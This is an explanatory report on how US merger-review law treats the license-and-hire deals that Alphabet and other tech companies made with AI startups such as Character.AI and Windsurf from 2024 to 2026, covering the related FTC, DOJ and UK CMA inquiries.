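# Alphabet's License-and-Hire Deals and US Antitrust Scrutiny, 2024 to 2026

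## How US merger review works and where license-and-hire deals fall

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, hired more than 20 people from the startup Contextual AI and licensed its technology without buying the company.

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company pays a startup for a technology license and hires its leaders and key staff, while the startup stays legally separate. If Alphabet had bought a startup outright at a high enough price, federal law would have required both companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division (DOJ), which share merger enforcement, and to wait before closing. License-and-hire deals usually go ahead without that notice because of how the law defines an acquisition.

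Lawyers and reporters mostly call these deals "acquihires", which the law firm WilmerHale, in *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*, traces to a blend of "acquiring" and "hiring". Originally, the word meant that a buyer took over a startup's assets and hired its employees, often because the startup had failed and only the team was worth having. *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026), from the law firm Torys, describes how this practice developed into a structure for multibillion-dollar deals with no formal purchase. The Congressional Research Service, in *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), distinguishes an "acquihire", an acquisition motivated mainly by the target's employees, from a "reverse acquihire", in which one company hires another's key employees and licenses its intellectual property without formally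 acquiring it.

Few people keep to the distinction, and "acquihire" now commonly covers both. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, prefers "HALO", for "hire-and-license-out", a term the writer Kevin Kwok coined in July 2025. CCIA insists in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026), sent to the agencies, that such deals are not acquisitions. The choice of term therefore tends to favor one side of the legal argument.

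### Section 7 and the HSR Act

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bars a company from acquiring another's stock or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". For the law's first six decades, companies did not have to tell the government about a merger beforehand. They could close a harmful deal before anyone had examined it, and the agencies then had to sue to break up the merged business. According to the Congressional Research Service, reformers compared this to "trying to unscramble an omelet". Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), which kept the Section 7 test and added a requirement to notify the government and wait before closing.

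Whether the parties must file depends first on what the buyer acquires. The FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2013) lists voting securities, interests in unincorporated entities, and assets. Voting securities are usually ordinary shares. An interest in a partnership or a limited liability company counts only if it gives the holder control. If the buyer acquires nothing on the list, the parties do not have to file, whatever the price.

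The duty to file also depends on size. For 2026, the minimum deal value at which it can arise is $133.9 million, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). Above $535.5 million, the parties must file regardless of their own size, unless an exemption applies. Between those two figures, the deal must also meet a size-of-person test. One side must have annual net sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million, and the other at least $26.8 million, according to the law firm Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026*. These figures apply to whole corporate groups, so Alphabet far exceeds the higher one, while a young startup with little revenue and little cash may fall short of the lower one. An outright purchase for less than $133.9 million needs no filing either, so in deals that small, the choice between buying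 and licensing makes no difference to reporting.

Parties that do have to file send the form to both agencies, pay a fee of between $35,000 and $2.46 million depending on the deal's value, and wait, usually for 30 days. One agency takes the case and can let the waiting period run out, end it early if the parties ask, or issue a "second request" for more documents and information. After a second request, the parties cannot close until they have substantially complied and waited a further period, usually 30 days. Gathering the material often takes months. If the agency still has concerns, it can negotiate a settlement or ask a federal court to block the deal.

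A federal court in Texas noted in February 2026, when it struck down an expanded version of the filing form, that 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation or further request. A company as large as Alphabet can be less confident than most of avoiding both when it buys a promising startup in a field where it already competes.

The agencies generally may not disclose HSR filings, so no public register shows whether the parties to a particular deal filed. Claims that they did not file tend to rest on the companies' statements, press sources, or inferences from the deal's structure.

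Failing to file carries a maximum penalty of $53,088 for each day of violation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Agencies normally raise such penalties every year with inflation. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, cancelled the 2026 increase in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* because the government shutdown had left the Bureau of Labor Statistics without consumer price data for October 2025. At the maximum rate, a full year of violation costs a company about $19.4 million. That is a lot for a startup but little compared with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that, as WilmerHale notes, technology companies reportedly spend on these arrangements.

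### The parts of a license-and-hire deal

When a company buys a startup's shares, it also gets the startup's technology, contracts and debts. In a license-and-hire deal, the company instead pays a license fee and makes job offers. Investors and staff receive payments, and the startup carries on with whatever remains.

The law is most developed on the license. For this purpose, an exclusive license lets the licensee use the technology to the exclusion of everyone else, including the owner. The FTC reasoned in its 2013 notice that this is "substantively the same as buying the patent" and carries the same potential for harm, so the grant can count as an acquisition of assets. The notice's rule covers only drug patents, but the agency added that exclusive licenses in other industries could still be reportable. The principle also extends beyond patents. In a file from the early 1990s, the FTC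 (1994) staff treated a four-year exclusive license to patents and know-how in North America as the transfer of an asset. Know-how is the more relevant category for AI companies, since much of what they own is code, trained models and methods.

A non-exclusive license leaves the owner free to use the technology and to license it to others. FTC staff have long held that granting one "does not involve the acquisition of an asset", and they applied this view in a 1999 exchange of letters. A company wanted to buy rights to a prescription drug, plus inventory, for $15.12 million when the filing threshold was $15 million. The package included patent licenses under which the seller kept the right to use the patents. Management valued those licenses at between $0.5 million and $2.25 million and subtracted them, which left assets worth between $12.9 million and $14.6 million. The FTC staff agreed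 with the method. Under the same method, a deal consisting only of a non-exclusive license and some hiring would have no assets to count toward the threshold, even if the fee were several billion dollars.

Staff have read exclusivity strictly, too. In 2009 a drug company described a license that its own contract called exclusive, but under which the licensor kept the right to manufacture the product for the licensee and to run certain clinical studies. A license must be exclusive "even against the grantor" to count, the company's lawyers wrote, and the FTC (2009) staff agreed that this one did not. (The 2013 notice has since closed that particular gap for pharmaceutical patents.)

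All of this is staff guidance, which does not bind the Commission, and at least once staff said that a transfer of non-exclusive rights required a filing. In 1995 a patent owner proposed to take back the remaining non-exclusive rights of its only licensee, and the owner's lawyer drafted a letter recording that no filing was necessary. FTC staff called back to say that the parties must file, because the owner was eliminating its only competitor and would end up alone in the field (FTC, 1995). The facts differ from those of a license-and-hire deal, in which the startup keeps its rights, but the episode makes it harder to treat the rule on non-exclusive licenses as absolute.

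Hiring is simpler, because a job offer transfers nothing that the old employer owns. CCIA also argues that labor cannot be an "asset" because, under the Clayton Act, human labor is not a commodity or article of commerce. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since Congress wrote that provision to protect unions from antitrust suits, not to define a merger. Agency practice gives CCIA better support. In 2006 a company planned to pay more than $100 million to win a customer from a rival, and then to offer jobs to the employees who served that customer, between 18% and 25% of the rival's workforce. The company's lawyers argued that this created an asset instead of acquiring one, and that no filing was due at any price. FTC staff replied only "Agree" (FTC, 2006). But the rival kept at least three quarters of its employees and more than five other long-term contracts. The reply does not settle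 how staff would treat a deal that takes the founders and most of the engineers.

According to CCIA, these deals typically include a release of the startup's employees from their employment contracts and non-compete clauses. Only the startup can grant that release, because it is giving up a right it holds. This is arguably the part of the hiring that most resembles a sale.

How the filing rules treat payments to investors and staff depends on who pays whom, and for what. Salaries and signing bonuses are pay for work. In a rough analogy from the 1994 file, staff commented that a fair payment for consulting services is generally not part of an acquisition price. If the large company bought the investors' shares, it would be acquiring voting securities and would have to file above the thresholds. If the startup instead collects the license fee and pays its own shareholders, through a dividend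 or by buying back their stock, the investors still get their money but the large company holds no shares. That route is not automatically safe, because in 2020 FTC staff withdrew guidance under which special dividends could never count as a device for avoiding a filing.

Descriptions of the company left behind differ. Torys calls it "effectively a shell company", while CCIA calls it an "independent market participant". In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the agencies wrote of startups left "intact but not competitively viable". Which description fits varies from deal to deal, and it matters for the license as well as for competition. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), points out that a license can be non-exclusive in name but exclusive in fact, for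 example if the licensor dissolves soon after granting it. The licensee then has the technology to itself, because no owner is left to use it or license it to anyone else. The case for not filing therefore depends partly on the startup's survival, which nobody can be sure of on the day of signing, when the parties have to decide whether to file.

### The avoidance rule

Congress and the FTC expected companies to design deals around the filing requirement. Under the avoidance rule, section 801.90 of the HSR regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, 2010), the agencies disregard any transaction or device that parties use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the HSR Act to "the substance of the transaction". The history of the rule's use suggests that license-and-hire deals are not an obvious target, although its wording is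 broad enough to suggest that they are.

HSF Kramer describes the main cases. In the late 1980s, investors who wanted to build a stake in a company without alerting it had an investment bank buy some of the shares and agree to transfer them later. The government treated the bank as the investor's agent. Donald Trump, one of the investors who settled, paid $750,000 in 1988. The British construction group Beazer paid $760,000 in 1992 over a partnership it had used to acquire shares in the American company Koppers. In 2016 Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical equipment business before its financial year ended on March 31, which was too soon for merger clearance. Canon therefore paid $6.1 billion up front for a single non-voting share and options on the rest, while a company created for the deal held the voting shares until Canon had filed. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million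 in 2019.

The most recent case came in July 2026 and brought a record penalty. In 2024, Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart devices, agreed to buy a company called JC Medical for $115 million plus later milestone payments, just under the $119.5 million threshold then in force. At the same time, it agreed to invest $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech. The FTC (2026) alleged that the two payments were part of one transaction, and Edwards and Genesis settled for a combined $12 million while denying wrongdoing. The government had unusually direct evidence of intent. A&O Shearman's *FTC secures record USD12 million penalty for HSR avoidance* quotes an email in which Edwards assured another company that the purchase was "below the threshold! Intentional". The National Law Review calculates that Edwards still paid only about a quarter of the maximum daily penalty, and Genesis about 5%.

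In all of these cases, the buyer acquired, or was meant to acquire, the shares or the business. The disputes were over timing, who held the shares in the meantime, or how the parties had divided the price. A company that makes a license-and-hire deal never takes ownership of the startup, which is the main reason the precedents help the agencies so little.

The rule has two parts, purpose and substance, and a license-and-hire deal raises problems under both. To judge purpose, FTC staff apply a "but for" test, which asks whether the parties would have chosen this form if they had not had to file and wait. A legitimate business motive is no defense if the benefit comes from skipping the wait. Toshiba had a legitimate wish to book the money by the end of March, but staff still held it against the deal. By that standard, a technology company would have some difficulty defending a license it chose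 so that researchers could start right away rather than after a long review. But it may have had other reasons, such as not wanting the startup's products, debts or remaining employees. CCIA cites research finding that inventors whose employer is acquired are 20% more likely to leave, which would be a reason to recruit people directly. That research covered biotechnology, and how far it applies to AI laboratories is uncertain. The agencies would need the companies' internal documents to show which motive was decisive.

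Even if the agencies found an email as blunt as the one from Edwards, they would still have to apply the HSR Act to the substance of the deal, which must be an acquisition of voting securities, a controlling interest or assets. CCIA argues that two things that are not reportable separately do not become reportable together, and it cites FTC staff opinions to that effect. By CCIA's own description, those opinions concerned pairs of licenses, not a license combined with the departure of a whole team and a payout to shareholders. The agencies could reply that a team, its technology and its investors' exit add up to a business, and that a business is an asset. In the 2013 notice, the FTC described the general meaning of "asset" as "much broader" than its rule on drug patents.

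HSF Kramer thinks the avoidance rule should not reach these deals without some sign of subterfuge, and calls the contrary view "unsupported by precedent". The firm advises companies on mergers, and CCIA represents technology companies, so neither is neutral, but they are right that precedent doesn't support the contrary view. There is little precedent either way, because each of the cases above settled without a court deciding how far the rule extends.

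### Reporting and legality

The HSR Act governs whether the parties had to report a deal, and Section 7 governs whether the deal was lawful. Press accounts often confuse the two questions. Companies report thousands of harmless mergers, and a deal that nobody had to report can still break the law. The agencies may challenge such a deal even after it has closed.

The Edwards case shows that the filing requirement and the ban on anticompetitive mergers apply separately. One day after buying JC Medical, Edwards tried to buy JenaValve, the only other company in the United States with the same kind of heart valve in clinical trials. The FTC sued to stop the second purchase, arguing that it would harm competition, and a court granted a preliminary injunction in January 2026. The $12 million settlement was for failing to file for the first purchase, and the FTC did not have to prove that this purchase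 had harmed competition.

Section 7, like the filing requirement, covers acquisitions of stock or assets, so a company that did not have to file a license-and-hire deal because it acquired no asset can be expected to make the same argument in defense of the deal itself. The staff letters do not settle the point, because they concern filing and do not bind even the Commission. Courts have also read Section 7 broadly where intellectual property is involved. The 2013 notice quotes *SCM Corp. v. Xerox Corp.*, a 1981 appeals court decision, for the proposition that a patent is property and therefore an asset. If Section 7 did not apply, the agencies could turn to the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against anticompetitive agreements and monopolization, which does not require an acquisition. CCIA lists the Sherman Act among the tools that, in its view, make a new reporting duty unnecessary.

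Under any of these laws, the agencies would have to show some harm to competition, which the deal's structure does not prove. They would need market evidence about whether the startup was an actual or likely competitor, whether other firms could hire comparable people, and whether anyone still wants a license from the company left behind.

Sources differ on how often the agencies challenge deals below the reporting threshold. HSF Kramer writes that they routinely review and often challenge such deals, while the Congressional Research Service says challenges to completed mergers, including those below the threshold, are rare. Both can be true, since an agency may find and challenge an unreported deal before it closes. After closing, the agencies have to learn of the deal on their own and investigate it while the new employees are already at work. Their tools include the civil investigative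 demand, a legally binding demand for documents or answers that either agency can issue before any lawsuit. If the agencies win, a court can cancel a license or order a company to sell what it bought, but it has no comparable way to send a research team back to its former employer.

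## 2024: Google's Character.AI deal and the first US inquiries

Between March and August 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each made a license-and-hire deal with a startup that trained its own AI models. US antitrust agencies reportedly looked into all three deals but have not announced any results.

### Inflection and Adept

Microsoft made the first deal of this kind. On March 19, 2024, it announced that it had hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the 70 employees of the startup, which made the chatbot Pi. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the price comprised $620 million for a license to Inflection's models and about $30 million for a waiver of any legal claims over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay its investors.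 According to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*, those in its first major funding round got back 1.5 times their investment, those in a $1.3 billion round in 2023 got 1.1 times, and both groups kept their shares. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined the contracts. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) confirms the waiver and the non-exclusive license but blacks out the amounts. It also lists a larger credit line for Inflection and a promise that some of the departed engineers would keep helping Inflection for a time.

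On June 28, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, which was developing AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. David Luan, the chief executive, and four other co-founders joined Amazon's artificial general intelligence team, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). Amazon confirmed that it would pay for a non-exclusive license but did not disclose the amount. Citing people briefed on the deal, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* that Adept would receive around $25 million and keep about a third of its employees. Its investors, who had put in $414 million, would roughly get their money back. Adept's founders arranged the repayment using Amazon's money, but Amazon did not pay the investors directly, and the company's ownership did not change.

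Both buyers played down the technology they were paying to license. Amazon said its deal was not an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business or technology. Microsoft told the CMA that it took the license so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit, yet by Bloomberg's figures the license made up 95% of the price. According to Albergotti, Amazon could simply have hired the people it wanted, but founders who may need venture capital again do not want to leave their backers with a loss. If he is right, part of the license fee in such a deal serves to keep the founders in good standing with investors.

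### Google and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI after working at Google. Shazeer co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. De Freitas led development of Meena and LaMDA, two of Google's early conversational models. Shazeer left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had developed, according to Quartz. Character.AI's users talk to chatbots modeled on real people or fictional characters. By 2024 the startup had raised $150 million or $193 million, depending on the account, and its last funding round had valued it at $1 billion.

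On August 2, 2024, Character.AI announced that both founders and some of its researchers were joining Google, which would also get a non-exclusive license to its large language model technology. Regulators were already looking into the similar Microsoft and Amazon deals, as Cai noted in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (2024). According to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*, the license covered the startup's current technology, which suggests that Google got no rights to later work. DeepLearning.AI's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that 30 of about 130 employees moved. That is a much smaller share than at Inflection or Adept.

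The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid $2.7 billion, and its sources inside Google said that getting Shazeer and his senior colleagues back was the largest factor in that figure. Bloomberg, as cited by PYMNTS, reported that investors would sell at a valuation of $2.5 billion, well above that of the last round but half the $5 billion discussed in earlier talks with investors. The two figures need not conflict, since the first is a total payment and the second is a value for the company's shares. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last round. Inflection's investors had made a modest profit and Adept's had roughly broken even, so this was the first of the three deals to give investors a return close to that of a successful sale.

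Accounts differ on how the money reached those investors, which matters because Google would normally have had to file if it bought the shares itself at this price. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) described a buyout of existing investors' shares. According to a copy of The Verge's report on the site TechYes, Google was paying investors for their equity although "no company shares are technically changing hands". Employees were also getting cash for the shares they had already earned, and would get more as they earned the rest. Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a summary of a Financial Times article, says Character.AI itself bought out its investors with Google's money and distributed ownership among its employees. This last version best fits a structure meant to leave Google without stock.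 It also seems to come from Character.AI's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, who had been the company's general counsel.

Under Perella, Character.AI continued to compete for chatbot users but largely stopped competing to build the underlying models. It said it would put more resources into post-training, which adapts a finished model to a particular use. Its announcement, quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*, said it wanted "the flexibility to use our own or externally available LLMs". DeepLearning.AI's article went further, saying the company would stop developing its own models and use open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

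Character.AI was still operating a year after its founders left, but Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that its executives had discussed a sale with potential buyers. The executives had also discussed raising several hundred million dollars at a valuation of over $1 billion, roughly what the company had been worth before Google's deal. These talks are hard to reconcile with the idea that such deals leave only a shell, although looking for a buyer within a year suggests that the company's independence was not secure.

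Families in several states sued over harm to teenagers who used Character.AI's chatbots, including one who died by suicide. Their lawyers argued that Google was also responsible, although the two companies were separately owned. Google and Character.AI settled the cases in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

### Shazeer's departure

Shazeer stayed at Google for less than two years. In June 2026 he announced on X that he was joining OpenAI. He was then a vice president of engineering and co-led Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, according to Quartz (2026). Two days later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which could make their stock more attractive to researchers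 than stock in a company that is already public.

The buyer in a license-and-hire deal can keep the license, but the employees it hires can resign. Google still has its license, but it covers models from 2024, and the CMA found in the Microsoft case that such technology quickly becomes obsolete unless an expert team keeps developing it. Shazeer left after 22 months. If the Journal's sources were right about the price, his return was the most expensive part of the deal. The deal may still have been worth it, because Shazeer helped lead Gemini during that time and Google keeps the results. De Freitas was still a research scientist at Google DeepMind in January 2026. Shazeer could also have left if Google had bought Character.AI outright, but Google would still have owned the company.

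Shazeer's move also bears on whether these deals harm competition. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues in *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* that the agencies would struggle to show harm to consumers if the hired employees can leave freely. Shazeer could evidently leave for a direct competitor, which supports that argument. But he moved from one of the largest AI developers to another, and Character.AI did not get its model-building team back. A deal can reduce the number of independent developers even when the hired employees are free to leave.

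### The US inquiries

The first report of a US inquiry came before Google's deal. On June 6, 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to gain control of the startup without a merger review. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2024), the Journal cited an unnamed source and documents it had obtained, and said the FTC had subpoenaed both companies for documents going back two years. Inflection was a little over two years old, so the subpoena covered nearly its whole history.

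Microsoft told GeekWire that it took its reporting obligations under the HSR Act seriously and was "confident that we have complied". A company that believed no filing was due could say this without having filed.

The UK decision suggests how Microsoft might defend the deal. Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent", and that some pointed to additional motives. It redacted those motives, so the public cannot tell whether avoiding a US review was among them. The FTC has announced no complaint, settlement or closure in the Microsoft inquiry.

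On July 11, 2024, Senators Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren wrote to the heads of both federal antitrust agencies about what they called "reverse acqui-hiring" (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked the FTC to investigate Amazon's deal with Adept on the same basis as Microsoft's with Inflection. They argued that Amazon had "effectively acquired the company" and had avoided the filing that would have alerted the agencies. They also wrote that the FTC had "announced" its Microsoft investigation, although press accounts trace the news to the Wall Street Journal.

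Separately from their argument about filing, the senators argued that each deal weakened a rival of a company the buyer already backed. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and Adept had been competing with Anthropic to build general-purpose models. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and the letter called Inflection a major competitor of OpenAI. But the letter gives little evidence that either startup was a strong rival. Adept had failed to launch a successful commercial product, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024), and the CMA later found that Inflection put no significant pressure on Microsoft or OpenAI.

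In the same July 16 report, Reuters cited one person familiar with the matter as saying that the FTC had asked Amazon for more details of the Adept deal. CNBC then confirmed the inquiry through its own source. Albergotti also confirmed that the FTC had sent Amazon a list of questions, and wrote that the issue for regulators was whether the hiring amounted to an acquisition that had got around the notification rules. The FTC, Amazon and Adept declined to comment to Reuters, which described the inquiry as informal and noted that such inquiries do not always lead to an official investigation. The senators later said that their letter had prompted the inquiry. The timing is consistent with that, but Reuters linked the request to the FTC's broader concern about how companies were putting AI deals together. The FTC has not announced an outcome of this inquiry either.

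Google made its deal three weeks after the senators' letter, but the first report of an inquiry into it did not appear until May 22, 2025. According to Fortune (2025), people with knowledge of the matter said that the DOJ was investigating whether Google's agreement with Character.AI violated antitrust law. The department had recently told Google that it was examining whether the company had structured the deal to avoid formal merger scrutiny. By then the Trump administration had replaced the officials the senators had written to, which suggests that interest in these deals extended beyond the Biden administration.

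In a February 2026 letter, Senators Warren, Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote that the DOJ was "currently probing" the Google deal (U.S. Senate, 2026). Their source was Bloomberg's May 2025 report, so the letter does not independently confirm that the inquiry was still open. The DOJ has announced no lawsuit, settlement or closure, so the inquiry may still be running, or the staff may have dropped it.

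### The UK decision

The CMA opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's deal with Inflection on July 16, 2024. In a public decision on September 4, it found that the deal counted as a merger under UK law but cleared it. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits to chatbot sites and had not built a lasting base of users. Competitors did not see Pi's main selling point, emotional intelligence, as much of a threat, and they could have copied many of the features Inflection was developing. None of the potential business customers who had looked at Inflection's models named a feature that made them more attractive than those of established suppliers.

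US law depends on what the buyer acquired, whereas the test in the UK's Enterprise Act 2002 is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. The Act defines an enterprise as the activities of a business or part of them. The CMA can therefore consider the substance of a deal from the start, without first having to show that the parties meant to avoid a filing. It asks whether the buyer got more than it could have got by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market, and whether the old business's activities continue under the buyer's control.

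Microsoft's arguments resembled those a company would make in the United States. Microsoft said that Inflection's employees had resigned and accepted individual offers, none of which depended on anyone else's acceptance, and that Inflection still owned its products and technology and could license them to others. The CMA answered that Microsoft had acquired a team with established projects and shared know-how that could start work at once. It said such a team could be an enterprise even without a license, and that the license strengthened the case. It also noted that Inflection had to sign the waiver before Microsoft's job offers could go ahead, which makes it harder to see the hiring as a series of separate decisions by employees.

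The size tests also differ. The US filing threshold depends on the value of what the buyer acquires. Inflection did not meet the UK's turnover test, but the CMA can also review a merger, whatever the deal's price, if the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the merger adds to that share. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it considered that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. It estimated the combined share of UK chatbot visits at 60% to 70%, with Inflection contributing no more than 5%.

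Google's deal with Character.AI would less clearly count as a merger under the UK test than Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Character.AI kept its chatbots, its users and most of its staff, whereas nearly all of Inflection's team went to Microsoft. But Character.AI's founders and some of its researchers left for Google, and the company reportedly stopped building its own models. If building models counts as part of the activities of the business, the CMA could argue that Google took over that part.

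## 2025 to January 2026: Windsurf, Wiz and Hume AI

In July 2025, Google made a license-and-hire deal with the coding startup Windsurf for a reported $2.4 billion, less than two months after the first report of a DOJ inquiry into the Character.AI deal. Google was also trying to buy the cloud security company Wiz for $32 billion, a purchase that took almost a year to complete.

### OpenAI's failed bid

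Windsurf, formerly Codeium, made a program for writing and testing code with help from AI. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, Bloomberg reported in early May 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. OpenAI had exclusivity for a limited period, which normally bars the seller from negotiating with anyone else. A $3 billion purchase would ordinarily have required an HSR filing, since the 2025 threshold was $126.4 million.

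OpenAI never completed the purchase. Investing.com's *Cognition acquires Windsurf after failed OpenAI deal, key execs join Google* (2025) attributes this to concerns that Microsoft might get access to Windsurf's technology. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and sold a competing product, GitHub Copilot.

OpenAI's exclusivity on acquiring Windsurf expired on Friday, July 11. *Cognition, maker of the AI coding agent Devin, acquires Windsurf* (Zeff, TechCrunch, 2025) reports that Google made its own deal within hours. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and his co-founder, Douglas Chen, joined Google DeepMind with some of the research staff. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that they would work on "agentic coding", meaning AI that carries out programming tasks with little supervision (*The exclusivity on OpenAI's $3 billion acquisition for coding startup Windsurf*, 2025). Jeff Wang,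 Windsurf's head of business, became its interim chief executive.

Google confirmed the hires and said it was not taking a stake in Windsurf, but declined to discuss the financial terms. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) attributes the figure of about $2.4 billion to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*, citing a report by The Information, says the sum covers several years' pay for the new employees and a non-exclusive license to Windsurf's intellectual property. If these accounts are right, Google had nothing to report, even at a price about 19 times the threshold, because it acquired no shares and the FTC staff has long taken the view that obtaining a non-exclusive license is not acquiring an asset.

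### Who got the money

Accounts differ on how many people moved. Zeff put Windsurf's whole team at 250. A later TechCrunch article, *More details emerge on how Windsurf's VCs and founders got paid*, said that Google left about 200 employees behind, which would mean that around 50 moved. Fortune's *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (2025) said that about 250 were left out, but that was probably the size of the entire company.

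TechCrunch's sources said the $2.4 billion was split evenly, with $1.2 billion going to investors. The other half was presumably the pay package that The Information described. Divided among 50 people, it would average $24 million each, though the founders probably received far more and the engineers less.

Even if the agencies had treated the license as an asset under the filing rules, Google could have argued that the half meant as pay did not count toward the price. But the investors' half alone would still have been more than nine times the filing threshold.

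Investors received their half through a dividend, according to Peter Walker of Carta, a company that manages share records for startups. Walker (2025) wrote in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* that the license fee went to Windsurf, which paid it out to its shareholders. He was writing the day after the announcement and may have been describing the usual structure, not documents he had seen. A dividend would fit Google's statement that it took no stake.

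Walker also wrote that Google had structured the deal to avoid the scrutiny a real acquisition would bring. Many commentators have inferred this motive in license-and-hire deals, but Google has not confirmed it. Google had an obvious reason to hurry, since a competitor had just lost its exclusive claim on the company, but that reason would not be a defense under the FTC staff's "but for" test.

Most of the anger was about how the deal treated Windsurf's employees. In an ordinary acquisition, employees are paid for the shares they own, and the buyer often lets them keep shares they have not yet earned. Startup employees typically earn their shares over several years and get none until they have worked for one year, a rule known as a vesting cliff. According to TechCrunch's sources, Windsurf employees who had joined within the previous year got nothing from Google's deal.

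The investors left more than $100 million in the company. One source told TechCrunch that the investors had provided all of it, which would reduce their total to about $1.1 billion, while another said the founders had contributed equally. Several people said the money was enough to pay all the remaining employees at the share price implied by Google's deal. Paying them would have been fairer to employees than the first reactions suggested, but Windsurf could not then have used that money to run its business.

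### The sale to Cognition

Google's deal left Windsurf with its product, its customers and most of its staff. eCommerceNews reported that Windsurf had $82 million in annual recurring subscription revenue and more than 350 business customers, including Dell and Zillow. A person familiar with the deal had told Fortune that Windsurf would continue as an independent startup.

Three days later, on Monday, July 14, Cognition, the startup behind the coding agent Devin, announced that it had signed an agreement to buy Windsurf for an undisclosed price. The purchase included the intellectual property, the product, the trademark and the whole remaining team, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Windsurf. Cognition gave every Windsurf employee a share of the proceeds, waived the vesting cliffs and sped up the vesting of shares for work already done.

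The sale is evidence that Google's license was non-exclusive in practice as well as on paper. HSF Kramer was concerned that a startup granting such a license might dissolve, leaving the licensee as the only user of the technology. Windsurf's technology instead went to a Google competitor that wanted to sell it. An agency arguing that Google had taken over the business would have to explain how another company could buy its product, brand and customers three days later.

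Cognition bought Windsurf outright, so it would have had to submit a merger filing if the price was above $126.4 million and the parties met the other tests. Google reportedly spent $2.4 billion but bought nothing that ordinarily requires such a filing. Cognition's purchase ended Windsurf's independence, although Windsurf might not have been for sale that weekend if Google had not hired its leaders.

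Mohan now leads Google Antigravity, Google's product for programming with AI agents, according to the Google blog post *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026). Antigravity uses Google's Gemini 4 models, and scientists at Google have also used it outside software. *Google Antigravity* (Tian, Bileschi et al., 2026) presents it as a workbench for finding and ranking, within hours, new antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that can kill microbes.

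Antigravity is the kind of product Google said it was hiring the Windsurf team to work on. The people who built Windsurf now work on a competitor to it. Mohan was still at Google in late November 2026, more than 16 months after he joined. Noam Shazeer left Google 22 months after the Character.AI deal.

### The Wiz purchase

Wiz sells software that finds security weaknesses in the systems companies run on cloud services. Google first offered $23 billion for Wiz in 2024, and Wiz declined, according to The Daily Star's *Google completes the $32 bln acquisition of AI security platform Wiz*. Talks resumed early in 2025. On March 18, Google (2025) announced that it had signed an agreement to buy the company for $32 billion in cash.

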